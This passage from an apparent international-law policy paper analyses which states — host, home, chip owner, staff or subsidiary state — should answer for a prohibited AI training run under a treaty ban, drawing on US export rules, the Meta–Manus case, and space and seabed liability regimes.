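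Indonesia's stated policy comes closest to the supervision in *Pulp Mills*. The communication minister, Meutya Hafid, urged data center operators to know who their customers are and what those customers use the computing for, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). This is weaker than a requirement, but the authorities have also acted. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) reports that earlier in the year officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. It also quotes a Thai vice minister who promised closer scrutiny of data centers.

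These governments responded to a single powerful supplier, mostly within weeks of its new rule. Their responses suggest that hosts can be persuaded to supervise data centers, but it is too early to tell how well they will do it. They might respond more slowly to an international verifier that could not cut off their chips.

### Capacity, benefit and burden

The strongest practical objection is that many hosts lack the staff and technical knowledge to recognize a prohibited run. Malaysia's missing records show that a host may struggle even to find out who has the chips. Due diligence already requires somewhat less of states with less capacity, but if it required too little, the least capable hosts would have almost no duty, and developers could choose them for that reason.

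Helping the host is a better solution. Exporting countries could send the host a list of chips shipped to its territory, and the verifier could lend the host inspectors or check difficult cases itself. The agreement could then set a higher standard for hosts that had received help. A host would have a good defense if it had asked for help and got none, but not if it had refused help.

Hosts may also gain little from a run. In the running example, the developer rents 2,000 chips for a total of 1.44 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the rent is about $2.9 million, much of which goes to the chip owner in another country. The host gets some tax, electricity sales and a few jobs, while the developer keeps the model, so it seems unfair to make the host bear the main burden of policing the ban.

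This objection is more persuasive as a reason to help hosts with expenses than as a reason to relieve them of responsibility. Albania gained nothing obvious from the explosions in the Corfu Channel, but it was still obliged to warn the ships. Hosts also benefit from the industry as a whole. AsiaOne reports nearly $100 billion of investment in Malaysia's data centers since 2021. The other parties could reasonably share the cost of inspections or let hosts charge operators a fee.

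The last objection is that the host does not control the developer. It cannot order a parent company abroad to hand over its training plans, and it may not be able to identify who is behind a chain of subsidiaries. But it controls whether the data center may operate and can attach conditions to that permission. *From Compute to Coercion* suggests requiring providers to identify customers, preserve records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases. The state would still bear the international duty, and the providers would answer to national regulators.

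The reporting duty that Baker and colleagues propose would also protect honest hosts, because a prompt report is evidence that the host exercised due diligence. The agreement could encourage such reports by presuming due diligence if a host reports a run within, say, 48 hours of discovering it and shuts the run down, unless other evidence shows that the host had ignored earlier warnings.

A host could do all this and still miss a well-disguised run. It would then have met its duty, and any remaining case would have to be against a government with better access to the developer's plans and accounts.

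## The view that the firm's home state answers

The home state's government usually has the best access to a developer's plans and accounts, because the developer's ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The parent's executives approve the budget, decide how large a model to train, and keep the trained model. The home state can question them, examine the company's books, and fine the company or close it.

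On this view, the home state is responsible for failing to supervise the parent company, wherever the chips are, but it is not automatically responsible for every training run by a company based there.

### Why responsibility might follow the parent

A host state can stop a run by cutting the power, but the developer can continue elsewhere. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other data needed to resume. For a model with 70 billion parameters, about the right size for the running case, the parameters alone take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A full checkpoint might be one terabyte, which could be sent abroad in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the host shut down the cluster on day 10, the developer could rent another 2,000 chips and pass 10^24 operations less than five days after restarting.

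The developer could also plan from the start to move the run. If it trained for ten days in each of three countries, each cluster would perform about 6.8 × 10^23 operations, and each host could truthfully say that its cluster had stayed under the limit, even though the total broke the ban. The hosts could add up their figures if they knew the three jobs belonged to one run, but the home state could get the total from a single company.

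The home state also has remedies that a host lacks. It can order the parent to delete every copy of the model, forbid it to sell access, prosecute its directors and supervise its next project. A parent might hide a copy, but it would risk its whole business. By contrast, a customer that loses access to one data center loses at most the $2.9 million rent and some time.

The burden also seems fairer on the home state than on the host, because the home state is likely to gain more from the model in taxes, expertise and perhaps military uses. But a government that hopes for these gains has a reason not to look closely at how the company trained the model. The other parties should therefore hold the home state responsible for supervising the parent, but not rely solely on what it reports.

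Under the MIRI draft, the home state could still reply that a foreign subsidiary rented the chips. Negotiators could close this gap by extending the ban to every company the parent controls. They would still have to agree on how to decide a company's nationality.

### Two tests of a company's nationality

The traditional test is the place of incorporation, meaning the country under whose law the company exists. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction* (International Court of Justice, 1970). The company had its registered office in Toronto, and its subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia. In 1948 a Spanish court declared it bankrupt, and its property was later sold. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said held 88% of the shares.

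The court held that Belgium had no standing, according to a summary in UNHCR's web archive. Under the rules of diplomatic protection, a state may bring a claim over an injury to its own nationals, but the Spanish measures had targeted a Canadian company. The judges reasoned that national legal systems treat a company and its shareholders as separate. Shareholders do not own the company's assets and normally cannot act in its name, so they can lose money without anyone having infringed their rights.

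*Barcelona Traction* is an imperfect guide to an AI agreement because it decided which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, not which state is responsible for the company's conduct. The judges also did not have to choose between place of incorporation and registered office, since both were in Canada. The case does reveal a weakness of the test. By Belgium's account, Canada had stopped protecting the company in 1952, so once the court rejected Belgium's claim, no government was pursuing the matter.

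In the running example, the incorporation test would make the government of the subsidiary's country responsible for a prohibited run by a company it may know only as an entry in a register. A developer could also choose the country with the most lenient government just by filing incorporation papers there.

In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed an exception, for diplomatic protection, to the rule that a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. If foreign nationals control the company and it does no substantial business in that state, it takes the nationality of another state that is the seat of both its management and its financial control. By analogy, the subsidiary in the running case would probably count as the home state's company.

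American chip controls use a different test, based on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this test to November 17, 2023. Since then, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5. That group covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose, wherever it is registered.

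The ultimate-parent test is harder to manipulate, because a developer gains nothing by adding another subsidiary and would have to move its actual headquarters. The United States also uses the test to favor its own companies. In the five countries where licenses are required because of the diversion risk, companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

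### How the American remote-access rule works

Until November 2026, the ultimate-parent test applied to companies that obtained chips but not to those that rented time on them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export regulations did not cover providing cloud computing. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore legally use them in a data center abroad. The rule in force since November 19, 2026 narrows this gap.

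Anyone who exports or re-exports the chips, or transfers them within a country, must get a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to give significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Group D:5. The data center's location does not matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes indirect access, so putting a reseller between the data center and the developer does not avoid the rule. Exporters and data centers must also check who owns their customers. The bureau reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online stores use to suggest products.

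"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or total processing performance. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s.

At 40% utilization, those chips would perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second,

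and would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days. The cluster in the running case has about 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold. If the developer's home state were in Group D:5, a party that supplied the chips knowing of this use would need a license.

The American threshold measures the computing capacity available to a customer, while the ban in the running case limits total computation. Capacity is easier to regulate because a data center can count the chips before the job begins. But a developer could rent 757 H100s and complete the same run in about 79 days without triggering the license requirement. A training ban that used this threshold would also need a time limit or a running total of computation.

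The rule accounts for companies that might divide their computing among several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold covers a single data center or a group of "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the developer spread its 2,000 chips over three sites, each would have about 10.6 million TPP, just under the threshold, but an operator that ran the three as one system would have to add their TPP together.

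The outcome is less clear if three unrelated operators each supply one site and the developer's own software connects them. The sites would be training one model, but the operators, who might not even know about each other, could argue that their facilities did not form a unified whole.

The duty continues after the original export. Suppose a data center buys 2,000 chips for local customers and a year later offers them all to a company with a Chinese parent. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale. The rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server. A training ban would need a similar continuing duty, because a lawful sale could precede a prohibited run by years.

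Data centers that already provided such services before the rule was published have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Under this wording, an operator that applies in time could still miss the deadline because the bureau is slow. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier services open to challenge.

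None of this makes China, or any other state, responsible for a training run. The rule sets out when companies need a license from Washington. A company that ignores it breaks American law, but the violation is not a finding against the government of the parent company's home state. Neither is a refused license or the rule's warning to countries that tolerate evasion.

The bureau treats the location of the parent company's headquarters as a sign of risk, because models trained on the chips could support military and intelligence work. An AI agreement could adopt the same definition of an ultimate parent, but the agreement itself would have to create the home state's duty. It would also have to treat American and Chinese parents alike, which the export rule does not do.

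### Citizens who work abroad

A home state can also regulate its citizens when they are abroad. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to prohibited activities that its nationals carry out anywhere, and to give other parties legal assistance.

The duty covers "natural persons", meaning people and not companies. A similar clause in an AI agreement would apply to an executive who ordered the run or a researcher who carried it out, but not to the subsidiary that signed the cloud contract.

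Suppose the lead researcher in the running case is a citizen of the home state who lives in the staff state. The home state would have to make her part in the run a crime, even though neither she nor the chips were on its territory. Its police could not arrest her abroad, so it would have to wait for her to return or ask the staff state to extradite her. If she were a citizen of a sixth country, the duty would fall on that country instead. Nationality therefore supports the home-state view only for staff who are citizens of the home state, and a team with ten nationalities could involve ten governments.

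The offense would also need careful drafting. A chemist who makes a nerve agent usually knows what it is, but an engineer who repairs the software that loads training data may not know how many operations the whole run will take. The law could limit punishment to people who knew the run would break the ban or deliberately avoided finding out. In the running case, that would probably include whoever chose the number of chips and the length of the run.

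The home state would not be responsible for every citizen who broke a law against prohibited training runs, but if it had never passed such a law, it would be in breach even before anyone started a run.

The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, but many parties still lack criminal laws that apply abroad. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, which include criminal law that applies abroad. The OPCW (2024) had counted 131 parties with full provisions on acts abroad, seven with partial ones and 55 with none on record. These figures rely on governments' own reports. An AI agreement would probably have similar gaps for years, and developers could recruit from countries that had not yet passed a law.

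### How China treated Manus

The home-state view is harder to apply when the company itself leaves its home state. Manus, a Chinese-founded developer of AI agents (software that carries out tasks such as research and report writing), left China in 2025. According to ChinaTechNews's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Butterfly Effect, the startup behind Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. The American technology company Meta bought Manus that December.

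China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's acquisition of Manus on January 8, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March, the authorities barred Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it.

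The decision was one sentence long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). It referred to the Manus "project" rather than a company. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the authorities were looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) still called Manus a Singapore-based company when it reported the order, so China's claim apparently did not depend on denying that the company had moved.

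Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, explains the decision in *The Meta-Manus deal* as a preference for substance over form. In Zhou's view, the technology, founders, engineering skills and accumulated data all remained closely tied to China, so a new headquarters did not change the character of the business. The order gave no reasons, so this is an informed interpretation, not an official test.

The companies complied, though the deal had closed months earlier. Meta cut Manus and its staff off from Meta's internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By September the founders had regained control. Future ownership was still unsettled, and there was talk of the Chinese company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent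 Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

Manus has not been accused of breaking any limit on training. But if it had conducted a prohibited run, the state responsible would have depended on the date and the test used, as this table shows.

| Date of the imagined run | Situation of Manus | Home state by ultimate parent's headquarters | Home state by origin of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
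| March 2025 | Based in China | China | China |
| October 2025 | Based in Singapore | Singapore | China |
| February 2026 | Owned by Meta | United States | China |
| September 2026 | Independent again, based in Singapore | Singapore, unless a new parent takes over | China |

Washington could have attributed the February 2026 run to China because of the company's origins, and Beijing could have attributed it to the United States because of the company's American owner. An AI agreement would have to choose between origin and ownership in advance. The parent company's current headquarters is the better starting point, because founders and technology can stay connected to a country long after its government has lost any practical influence over the company.

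Beijing used its power to keep a valuable company out of American hands, but did not offer to take responsibility for what the company did. Still, after ordering the sale of a Singapore-based company to be reversed, Beijing would find it awkward to say later that the company was entirely outside its jurisdiction. It could reply that control over the sale of technology developed in China does not give it control over what the company does with chips in Singapore. The distinction is reasonable, but due diligence depends on what a state can actually do, and China could at least stop the founders from traveling.

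The travel ban depended on the founders being in China. A team that had moved abroad completely, with a buyer that had no business in China, might have ignored the order. In other cases, the authorities seem to prefer acting earlier. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese agencies told the AI companies Moonshot AI and Stepfun to reject American investment unless they had clearance.

An AI agreement could use a milder form of this approach. Before a large developer moved its headquarters, the old home state would have to send its records of current training runs to the new one. The old home state would not need the power to forbid the move. That power might lead founders to start their companies abroad, and states could easily use it to keep successful companies at home for reasons unrelated to the ban.

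### Moves during a run, split headquarters and distant parents

A developer might also move while the run is under way. If the parent in the running case moved its headquarters on day 20, after the run had passed 10^24 operations, the old home state would still be responsible for any failure to prevent the violation. The new home state would have to stop the remaining ten days of training and deal with the model. If the parent's nationality were determined as of the day the run crossed the limit, a later move would not end the old home state's responsibility.

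Split headquarters are more difficult. If the parent's board meets in one country, its finance department is in another and its head of research works in a third, each government could say the real headquarters is elsewhere. The International Law Commission's exception would not help, because it requires management and financial control to be in the same foreign state. A parent that separated them would keep the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, which might have the weakest connection to its work.

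The parties could instead require every developer that wants to use more than a certain number of chips to name its home state beforehand. That state would have to accept the role, and other parties could object if the developer had no real management there. If a developer named no state, responsibility could fall on the state where its executives approved the run. Some developers would look for a lenient state, but the other parties would know which one to watch.

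A joint venture with two equal owners may have no single ultimate parent. Requiring both owners' home states to supervise it would make more sense than choosing one state based on the owners' shares of the profits, since either owner might be able to block a large training run.

The board of a large parent company may know little about what its subsidiaries do, and may never see a contract as small as the one in the running case. The home state's responsibility then depends on what it required the parent to find out. If the state made parent companies report any subsidiary that rented more than, say, 500 H100s, it could reasonably blame a board that never asked. If it had no such rule, the board's ignorance would be partly the state's own fault.

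Like a host state that was deceived, a home state is in a stronger position if the parent had reasonable checks and the subsidiary gave the parent false figures. The home state should also get some leeway if the parent is an investment fund that takes no part in management, because the subsidiary's managers, possibly in another country, will hold the useful records. The home state could still order the fund to replace those managers.

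In the summer of 2026, Meta and Manus were reversing Meta's acquisition of Manus, and Meta had already separated the two companies' operations and data. Until ownership changed hands, the ultimate-parent test would still have identified the United States as Manus's home state. Washington could have ordered Meta to stop a prohibited run by Manus, but it might have learned about the run sooner from Singapore than from Meta.

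## The view that every state with a defined link answers together

The parties to an AI agreement could list in advance the links that connect a state to a training run, such as hosting the data center or being home to the developer's parent company, and require every state with a listed link to answer for the run. They would then not have to choose between the host state and the home state.

Having every linked state answer together would save time. The MIRI draft gives a suspected state five days to explain itself. If a complaining state learned of the run on day 8 and approached the five states one after another, each could point to the next, and the last explanation might arrive on day 33, after the training had ended. If it notified all five at once, it would have every explanation by day 13, while the run was still below 10^24 operations. It could also compare the answers and might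 find, for example, that the developer had told the host it was using the chips at 19% utilization, while the chip owner's records showed 40%.

On this view, every state with a defined link to the run must explain, hand over records and help to end the run. The link does not prove that the state did anything wrong, and any penalty depends on what the state itself did or failed to do. Two older treaty systems, for satellites and deep-sea mining, identify the answerable states in a similar way.

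### Launching states and the Cosmos 954 claim

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) defines a "launching State" as one that launches a space object, procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. A single launch can therefore have several launching states, such as one that pays for it, another that carries it out and a third that provides the site.

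States that jointly launch a space object are jointly and severally liable for the damage it causes, so a victim can demand full compensation from any of them. The state that pays can then seek contributions from the others. The states may agree on their shares beforehand, but the agreement does not bind the victim. A state that provides the territory for the launch counts as a participant, even if it contributes nothing else. For damage on the ground, liability is absolute, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

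The convention's best-known test began on January 24, 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear power source, crashed in northern Canada. According to Health Canada's *COSMOS 954*, the crash scattered radioactive material over 124,000 square kilometers. Canadian and American teams worked until October but recovered only about 0.1% of the power source.

Early in 1979, Canada claimed slightly over C$6 million from the Soviet Union. *After the Fall* recounts that Canada asked only for the extra costs of the clean-up, without interest, and that negotiations did not begin for almost a year. On April 2, 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. Under the protocol, which appears in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, this was a "full and final settlement". The Soviet government did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

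Canada had a fairly easy case, since nobody disputed whose satellite it was and the convention did not require proof of fault. Canada still waited more than three years and received about half of what it had claimed. The claim involved only one launching state, so it did not test whether several would pay together.

The convention is also an incomplete model for private activity. Its definition covers states that launch or procure a launch, but does not mention the nationality of a private company that launches from another country. A developer's home state could use the same gap to argue that it neither conducted nor ordered the run. The rules for deep-sea mining are more helpful because they deal directly with private companies.

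### Sponsors of deep-sea mining

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if a state sponsors it. The company needs sponsorship from the state whose nationality it holds and, if another state or its nationals effectively control the company, from that state too. A subsidiary registered in one country and controlled from another therefore needs two sponsors. No state has to agree to be a sponsor, and a company without all the necessary sponsors cannot get a contract.

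Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsored a company's seabed mining application in 2008 but later feared that a developing state could lose "more than it actually has" if it had to pay for damage at sea. At Nauru's prompting, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates such mining, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what sponsoring states owe.

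The chamber's advisory opinion, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), was fairly reassuring for Nauru. A sponsoring state must exercise due diligence but need not guarantee that the company will comply. It also needs laws and administrative measures that stay in force for as long as the company's contract lasts, because contractual promises alone may be unenforceable.

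A sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duty, damage occurred, and the failure caused the damage. Where a company has several sponsors, the chamber considered them jointly and severally liable unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise. A sponsor that took all necessary and appropriate measures is exempt, so it presumably does not have to pay for damage caused by another sponsor's failure.

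The judges declined to set a generally lower standard for developing countries. They did not want companies from rich countries to set up subsidiaries in poorer ones in the hope of lighter regulation, which would create sponsoring states "of convenience". A state's capabilities could still affect some specific duties, such as how it applies the precautionary approach. Their approach is stricter than the International Law Commission's commentary on hazardous activities, which takes a state's economic level into account. For AI, the chamber's approach seems to suit the subsidiary's state, where a company needs little more than a registration, better than a poor host state that has to inspect large data centers.

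The chamber also accepted that if a mining company cannot pay for all the damage and its sponsor has done its duty, nobody owes the rest. Some governments argued that the sponsor should cover the shortfall, but the chamber rejected this and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover it. The same problem could arise with the subsidiary in the running case, which may own almost nothing besides a cloud contract. The parties to a training ban could require a deposit or insurance before such a company rents a large cluster.

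### A list of links for a training run

An AI agreement could combine these two approaches. As with satellites, the links would apply automatically, including to the state that provides the territory. As with mining, they would cover private companies, and a developer would need the linked states' consent before starting a large lawful run. The agreement could require consent above 10^22 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft already requires approval. A developer that started such a run without consent would break the rule, but the linked states would still have to answer for the run.

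The table sets out one possible list for the running case. The thresholds and duties are suggestions, since neither treaty deals with computing.

| State | What creates the link | What the state should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Home state | The developer's ultimate parent has its headquarters there | It made the parent report large rentals by its subsidiaries |
| Host state | At least a tenth of the computing took place there | It registered the cluster and checked what the developer declared |
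| Owner state | A company based there owned at least a tenth of the chips | It required owners to obtain usage records and keep a right to end the lease |
| Staff state | People who could start, enlarge or stop the run worked there | It made knowing participation a crime and investigated warnings |
| Subsidiary's state | The company that signed the cloud contract is registered there | It knew who really owned the company |

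The thresholds keep the list manageable, since without them a contractor who fixed one file while traveling could add another state to it. But a developer could exploit them by renting 100 chips from each of 20 owners in different countries, so that each supplied only 5% of the total. The agreement could prevent this by naming the state of the largest owner if no owner supplied a tenth of the chips. If the developer trained for ten days in each of three countries, all three hosts would be on the list, and each would have to report its part of the total.

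The staff state is the most doubtful one to include. It can question the researchers and order them to stop, but it may not know that they are working on a large run, because a remote login looks much the same whether it controls 20 chips or 2,000. It would be reasonable to expect the staff state to act on warnings, but not to monitor every engineer's laptop.

The subsidiary's state has a smaller task. If it can name the subsidiary's real owner within five days, it has probably given the other parties most of the information it has. But if its register lists only a local law firm, it has helped hide the developer, even if no official meant to.

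A state may have several links to the same training run. If the home state were also the owner state, it would have to show that it had supervised both the parent company and the chip owner. Good supervision of the parent would not excuse a failure to regulate the chip owner.

### The owner state and the chip supplier's state

The owner state can correctly reply that, under the ordinary rules, a lessor does not conduct its customer's run. But the owner may still be able to stop the run, depending on its business. A cloud company that rents out its own chips by the hour deals with the developer and can suspend its account. An investment fund that leased its chips to the data center for five years may not know who the developer is and may have no right to ask. The owner state can fix this by requiring every large lease to give the owner usage records and a right to terminate. If the state did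 so and checked that owners used these rights, it should not face a penalty because one customer deceived an owner.

The existing rule on complicity would rarely apply to the owner state. Article 16 of the UN General Assembly's text covers a state that aids or assists another state in a wrongful act. The assisting state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. Moynihan (2016), writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, gives examples of assistance that raises questions under this rule. Some states outside the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 let its forces use their airspace or territory, and others helped the United States with its rendition program.

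The International Law Commission's commentary makes the test harder to meet. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary, the assisting state must intend the wrongful act to happen, and its help must contribute significantly, though it need not be essential. An owner state that deliberately supplied chips for a prohibited run therefore could not excuse itself by arguing that the developer would have found them elsewhere.

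Article 16 does not apply in the basic running case because the developer is private and no state conducted the run. Even if the home state's failure to supervise the developer were a wrongful act, leasing chips to a company does not help its government neglect its duties. A similar difficulty arises with armed groups. Article 16 refers only to aid to another state, so Just Security, a website on law and national security, raises the question of whether it covers states that assist such groups.

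An owner state that was also bound by the ban would be complicit if the home government ordered the run and a ministry in the owner state approved the lease, knowing its purpose and size and wanting the project to succeed. If the ministry knew nothing and a private company arranged the lease, the owner state gave no aid.

Many real cases would probably fall between these two. Suppose the chip owner warned the ministry on day 5 that a foreign government was paying for all 2,000 chips to run day and night, and the ministry filed the letter without acting on it. The ministry arguably did not know that the run would break the ban, and little suggests it wanted this to happen. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) proposes a broader test, under which the ignored letter might be enough because it covers a state that "knew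 or should have known" the circumstances. Political loyalty could also affect how closely the ministry looked. Nolte and Aust observe that cases of assistance have created dilemmas for close allies of the United States, including Canada and some EU members.

The state that originally exported the chips has a weaker link to the run. If a chip lasts five years, a 30-day run takes up 1.6% of its working life, and the sale may have happened years earlier. The exporting government would usually not have known about the run or intended to assist it. The case against it would be stronger if it licensed another shipment after learning that the same buyer had supplied a prohibited run.

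The chip supplier's state should therefore stay off the list. If supplying chips created a link, the United States would have to answer for almost every run on Nvidia's chips. A list that nearly always included the same country would do little to identify who had failed. The exporting state should still have to share its sales records, which may show who first received the chips.

A treaty could close the gap in Article 16 by forbidding parties to assist any prohibited run, whether a government or a company conducts it. The MIRI draft already has such a ban for prohibited research. Adding a "should have known" standard would cover the ministry that ignored the letter, without making every government responsible for a lease it had never heard of.

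### Several responsible states under general law

Even if an AI agreement contained no list, the general rules would allow more than one state to be responsible. The International Law Commission notes that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once. For example, if the home state and the staff state ran the project through a joint agency, the training could be the act of both.

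Under Article 47 of the Commission's articles, where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible for it. It may not recover more in total than it lost, and a state that pays may still have a claim against the others.

In the running case, however, the states committed separate omissions rather than the same act. The host may have failed to check a declaration, while the home state never made the parent report its subsidiaries. Article 47 has no rule for sharing the consequences of separate omissions.

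The International Court of Justice considered a similar problem in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had argued that the rules on state responsibility were hard to apply when many states had contributed to the harm over a long period. The court held that the rules can cover cases with several responsible states, and that an injured state may bring a claim against one of them without pursuing the others.

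Each state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so the judges also did not have to treat private emissions as the acts of states. By the same reasoning, neither the host state nor the home state could escape responsibility for a prohibited run by showing that the other had also failed to regulate.

Compensation also requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" connection between a state's wrongful act and the injury. The court rejected both the argument that causation is impossible to prove for climate damage and the argument that judges should presume it. Other causes of the injury do not by themselves excuse a state from paying.

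Causation is easier to analyze for a training run than for climate change. Each state's emissions add to a global total, and scientists can estimate its share. In the running example, the host state could have stopped the whole run by cutting the power, and the home state could have stopped it by ordering the parent company to end it. Each omission may therefore have been a cause of the entire violation. But this also makes blame harder to divide, because there is no obvious sense in which the host state contributed 40% and the home state 60%.

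Nollkaemper and colleagues propose that each state sharing responsibility for an indivisible injury owes the victim full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible. A state that pays in full may recover from the others. The rule applies whether the states committed a single wrongful act or separate ones. Their principles are not binding, because they are the work of legal scholars, who say that some of their interpretations are novel. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice also recalled its earlier statement that in certain situations a court should allocate responsibility for part of an injury among the actors. Parties that want full joint liability should therefore write it into the agreement.

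The agreement should rule out countermeasures against a linked state until there is evidence of that state's own breach, since a listed link does not prove wrongdoing. The principles would allow an injured state to take countermeasures against every state that shares responsibility. If five states were listed, a complaining government might be tempted to choose its main rival, or the country least able to retaliate.

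### Exposure, care and harm

States may refuse to sign if a link exposes them to unlimited claims. Nauru raised this fear over a single mining company, whereas an owner state might have dozens of chip-leasing firms with customers around the world. The space convention is only modest evidence that governments would accept such a risk, because launches in 1972 were rare, easy to see and mostly carried out by governments, unlike large training runs today.

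The parties could cap the compensation each state owes without weakening its other duties. ITLOS points out that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with limits on the amount. An AI agreement could do the same and pay for losses above the cap from a common fund. The duty to answer within five days would not be limited, but it would require little of a government beyond keeping the records it needs anyway.

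The list could also make each state less careful. If each of the five states independently had a 50% chance of noticing the run in time, all five would miss it only 3% of the time. But if each relaxed because four others were watching, and its chance fell to 10%, all five would miss it 59% of the time, compared with 50% for one attentive state alone.

Shared compensation could have the same effect. If criminals used the model to cause $100 million of damage and five careless states split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. A state could then save $10 million by skipping $30 million of inspections that would have prevented the run. When two space objects collide and damage a third state, the space convention divides the cost between the two launching states according to fault. This protects a careful state from paying for a careless one, but if all five states in the running case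 were equally careless, each would still pay only a fifth.

A better solution is a penalty that does not shrink as the number of offenders grows. Every linked state without a reporting rule could lose access to imported chips until it adopted one, whether it was the only offender or one of five.

The treaties on space and mining also differ from a training ban in what triggers liability. Launching a satellite is lawful, and the 1972 convention makes states pay if the satellite causes death, injury or loss of property. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that the earlier Outer Space Treaty established liability without explicitly requiring fault, or even a wrongful act. A prohibited run breaks the agreement once it passes 10^24 operations, even if the developer never uses the model and nobody suffers damage.

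Joint and several liability would be of little use in that case, because there would be no loss to compensate. The principles that Nollkaemper and colleagues propose would not apply either, because their definition of injury excludes the mere breach of a legal obligation. The linked states could still be responsible for the breach itself, as the International Court of Justice confirms in its climate opinion. Where a treaty protects a common interest, any party may demand that a violation stop and that the responsible state offer guarantees against repetition, but only an injured state may claim compensation for itself. A training ban would probably qualify, because each party gives up large runs on the understanding that the others will too.

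Ending a violation also differs from paying for damage, because any solvent state can pay the full amount but each linked state can do only part of the work of ending a run. The agreement should therefore specify each state's task. The host state would stop the cluster and preserve its logs, the owner state would obtain the usage records, the staff state would question the researchers, and the home state would make the parent surrender or delete the model. Joint liability would become useful if the parent had already sold a copy and the buyer used it to cause damage, because the victim could claim from any linked state whose failure had helped to cause the loss.

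## What the location of chips can prove

A complaining state has to know which state hosts a cluster before it can ask that state to shut the cluster down, or blame it for failing to. The contract may show which state that is if the developer rented space in a well-known data center, but the verifier has to prove where the chips were if the developer hid them or spread them over several countries.

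Evidence of location also has to prove when the chips were in the host state, because chips can be moved. At eight chips per server, 2,000 H100s fill 250 servers, which a few trucks could carry across a border. Proof that the chips were in the host state in March is weak evidence that they were there during a training run in January.

### The chip register in the MIRI draft

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility the party has declared to the verifier. Scher and colleagues chose a limit that few individuals would cross by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would also need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, even in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization. The cluster in the running case is 125 times the limit.

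Each party has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. The party must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, even within the country, the party must give 14 days' notice and wait for the verifier's approval. The verifier tracks new chips from the factory to installation, can demand custody records for transfers, and counts broken chips as working until it has certified their destruction.

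If all this works, inspectors can use a chip's serial number to find the building it is in. They might not find its owner, because the draft does not require the register to name one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), envisages a registry that also records which company bought each chip. The parties should add the buyer to the register, along with any company that leases the chips, because the owner state may otherwise stay unknown.

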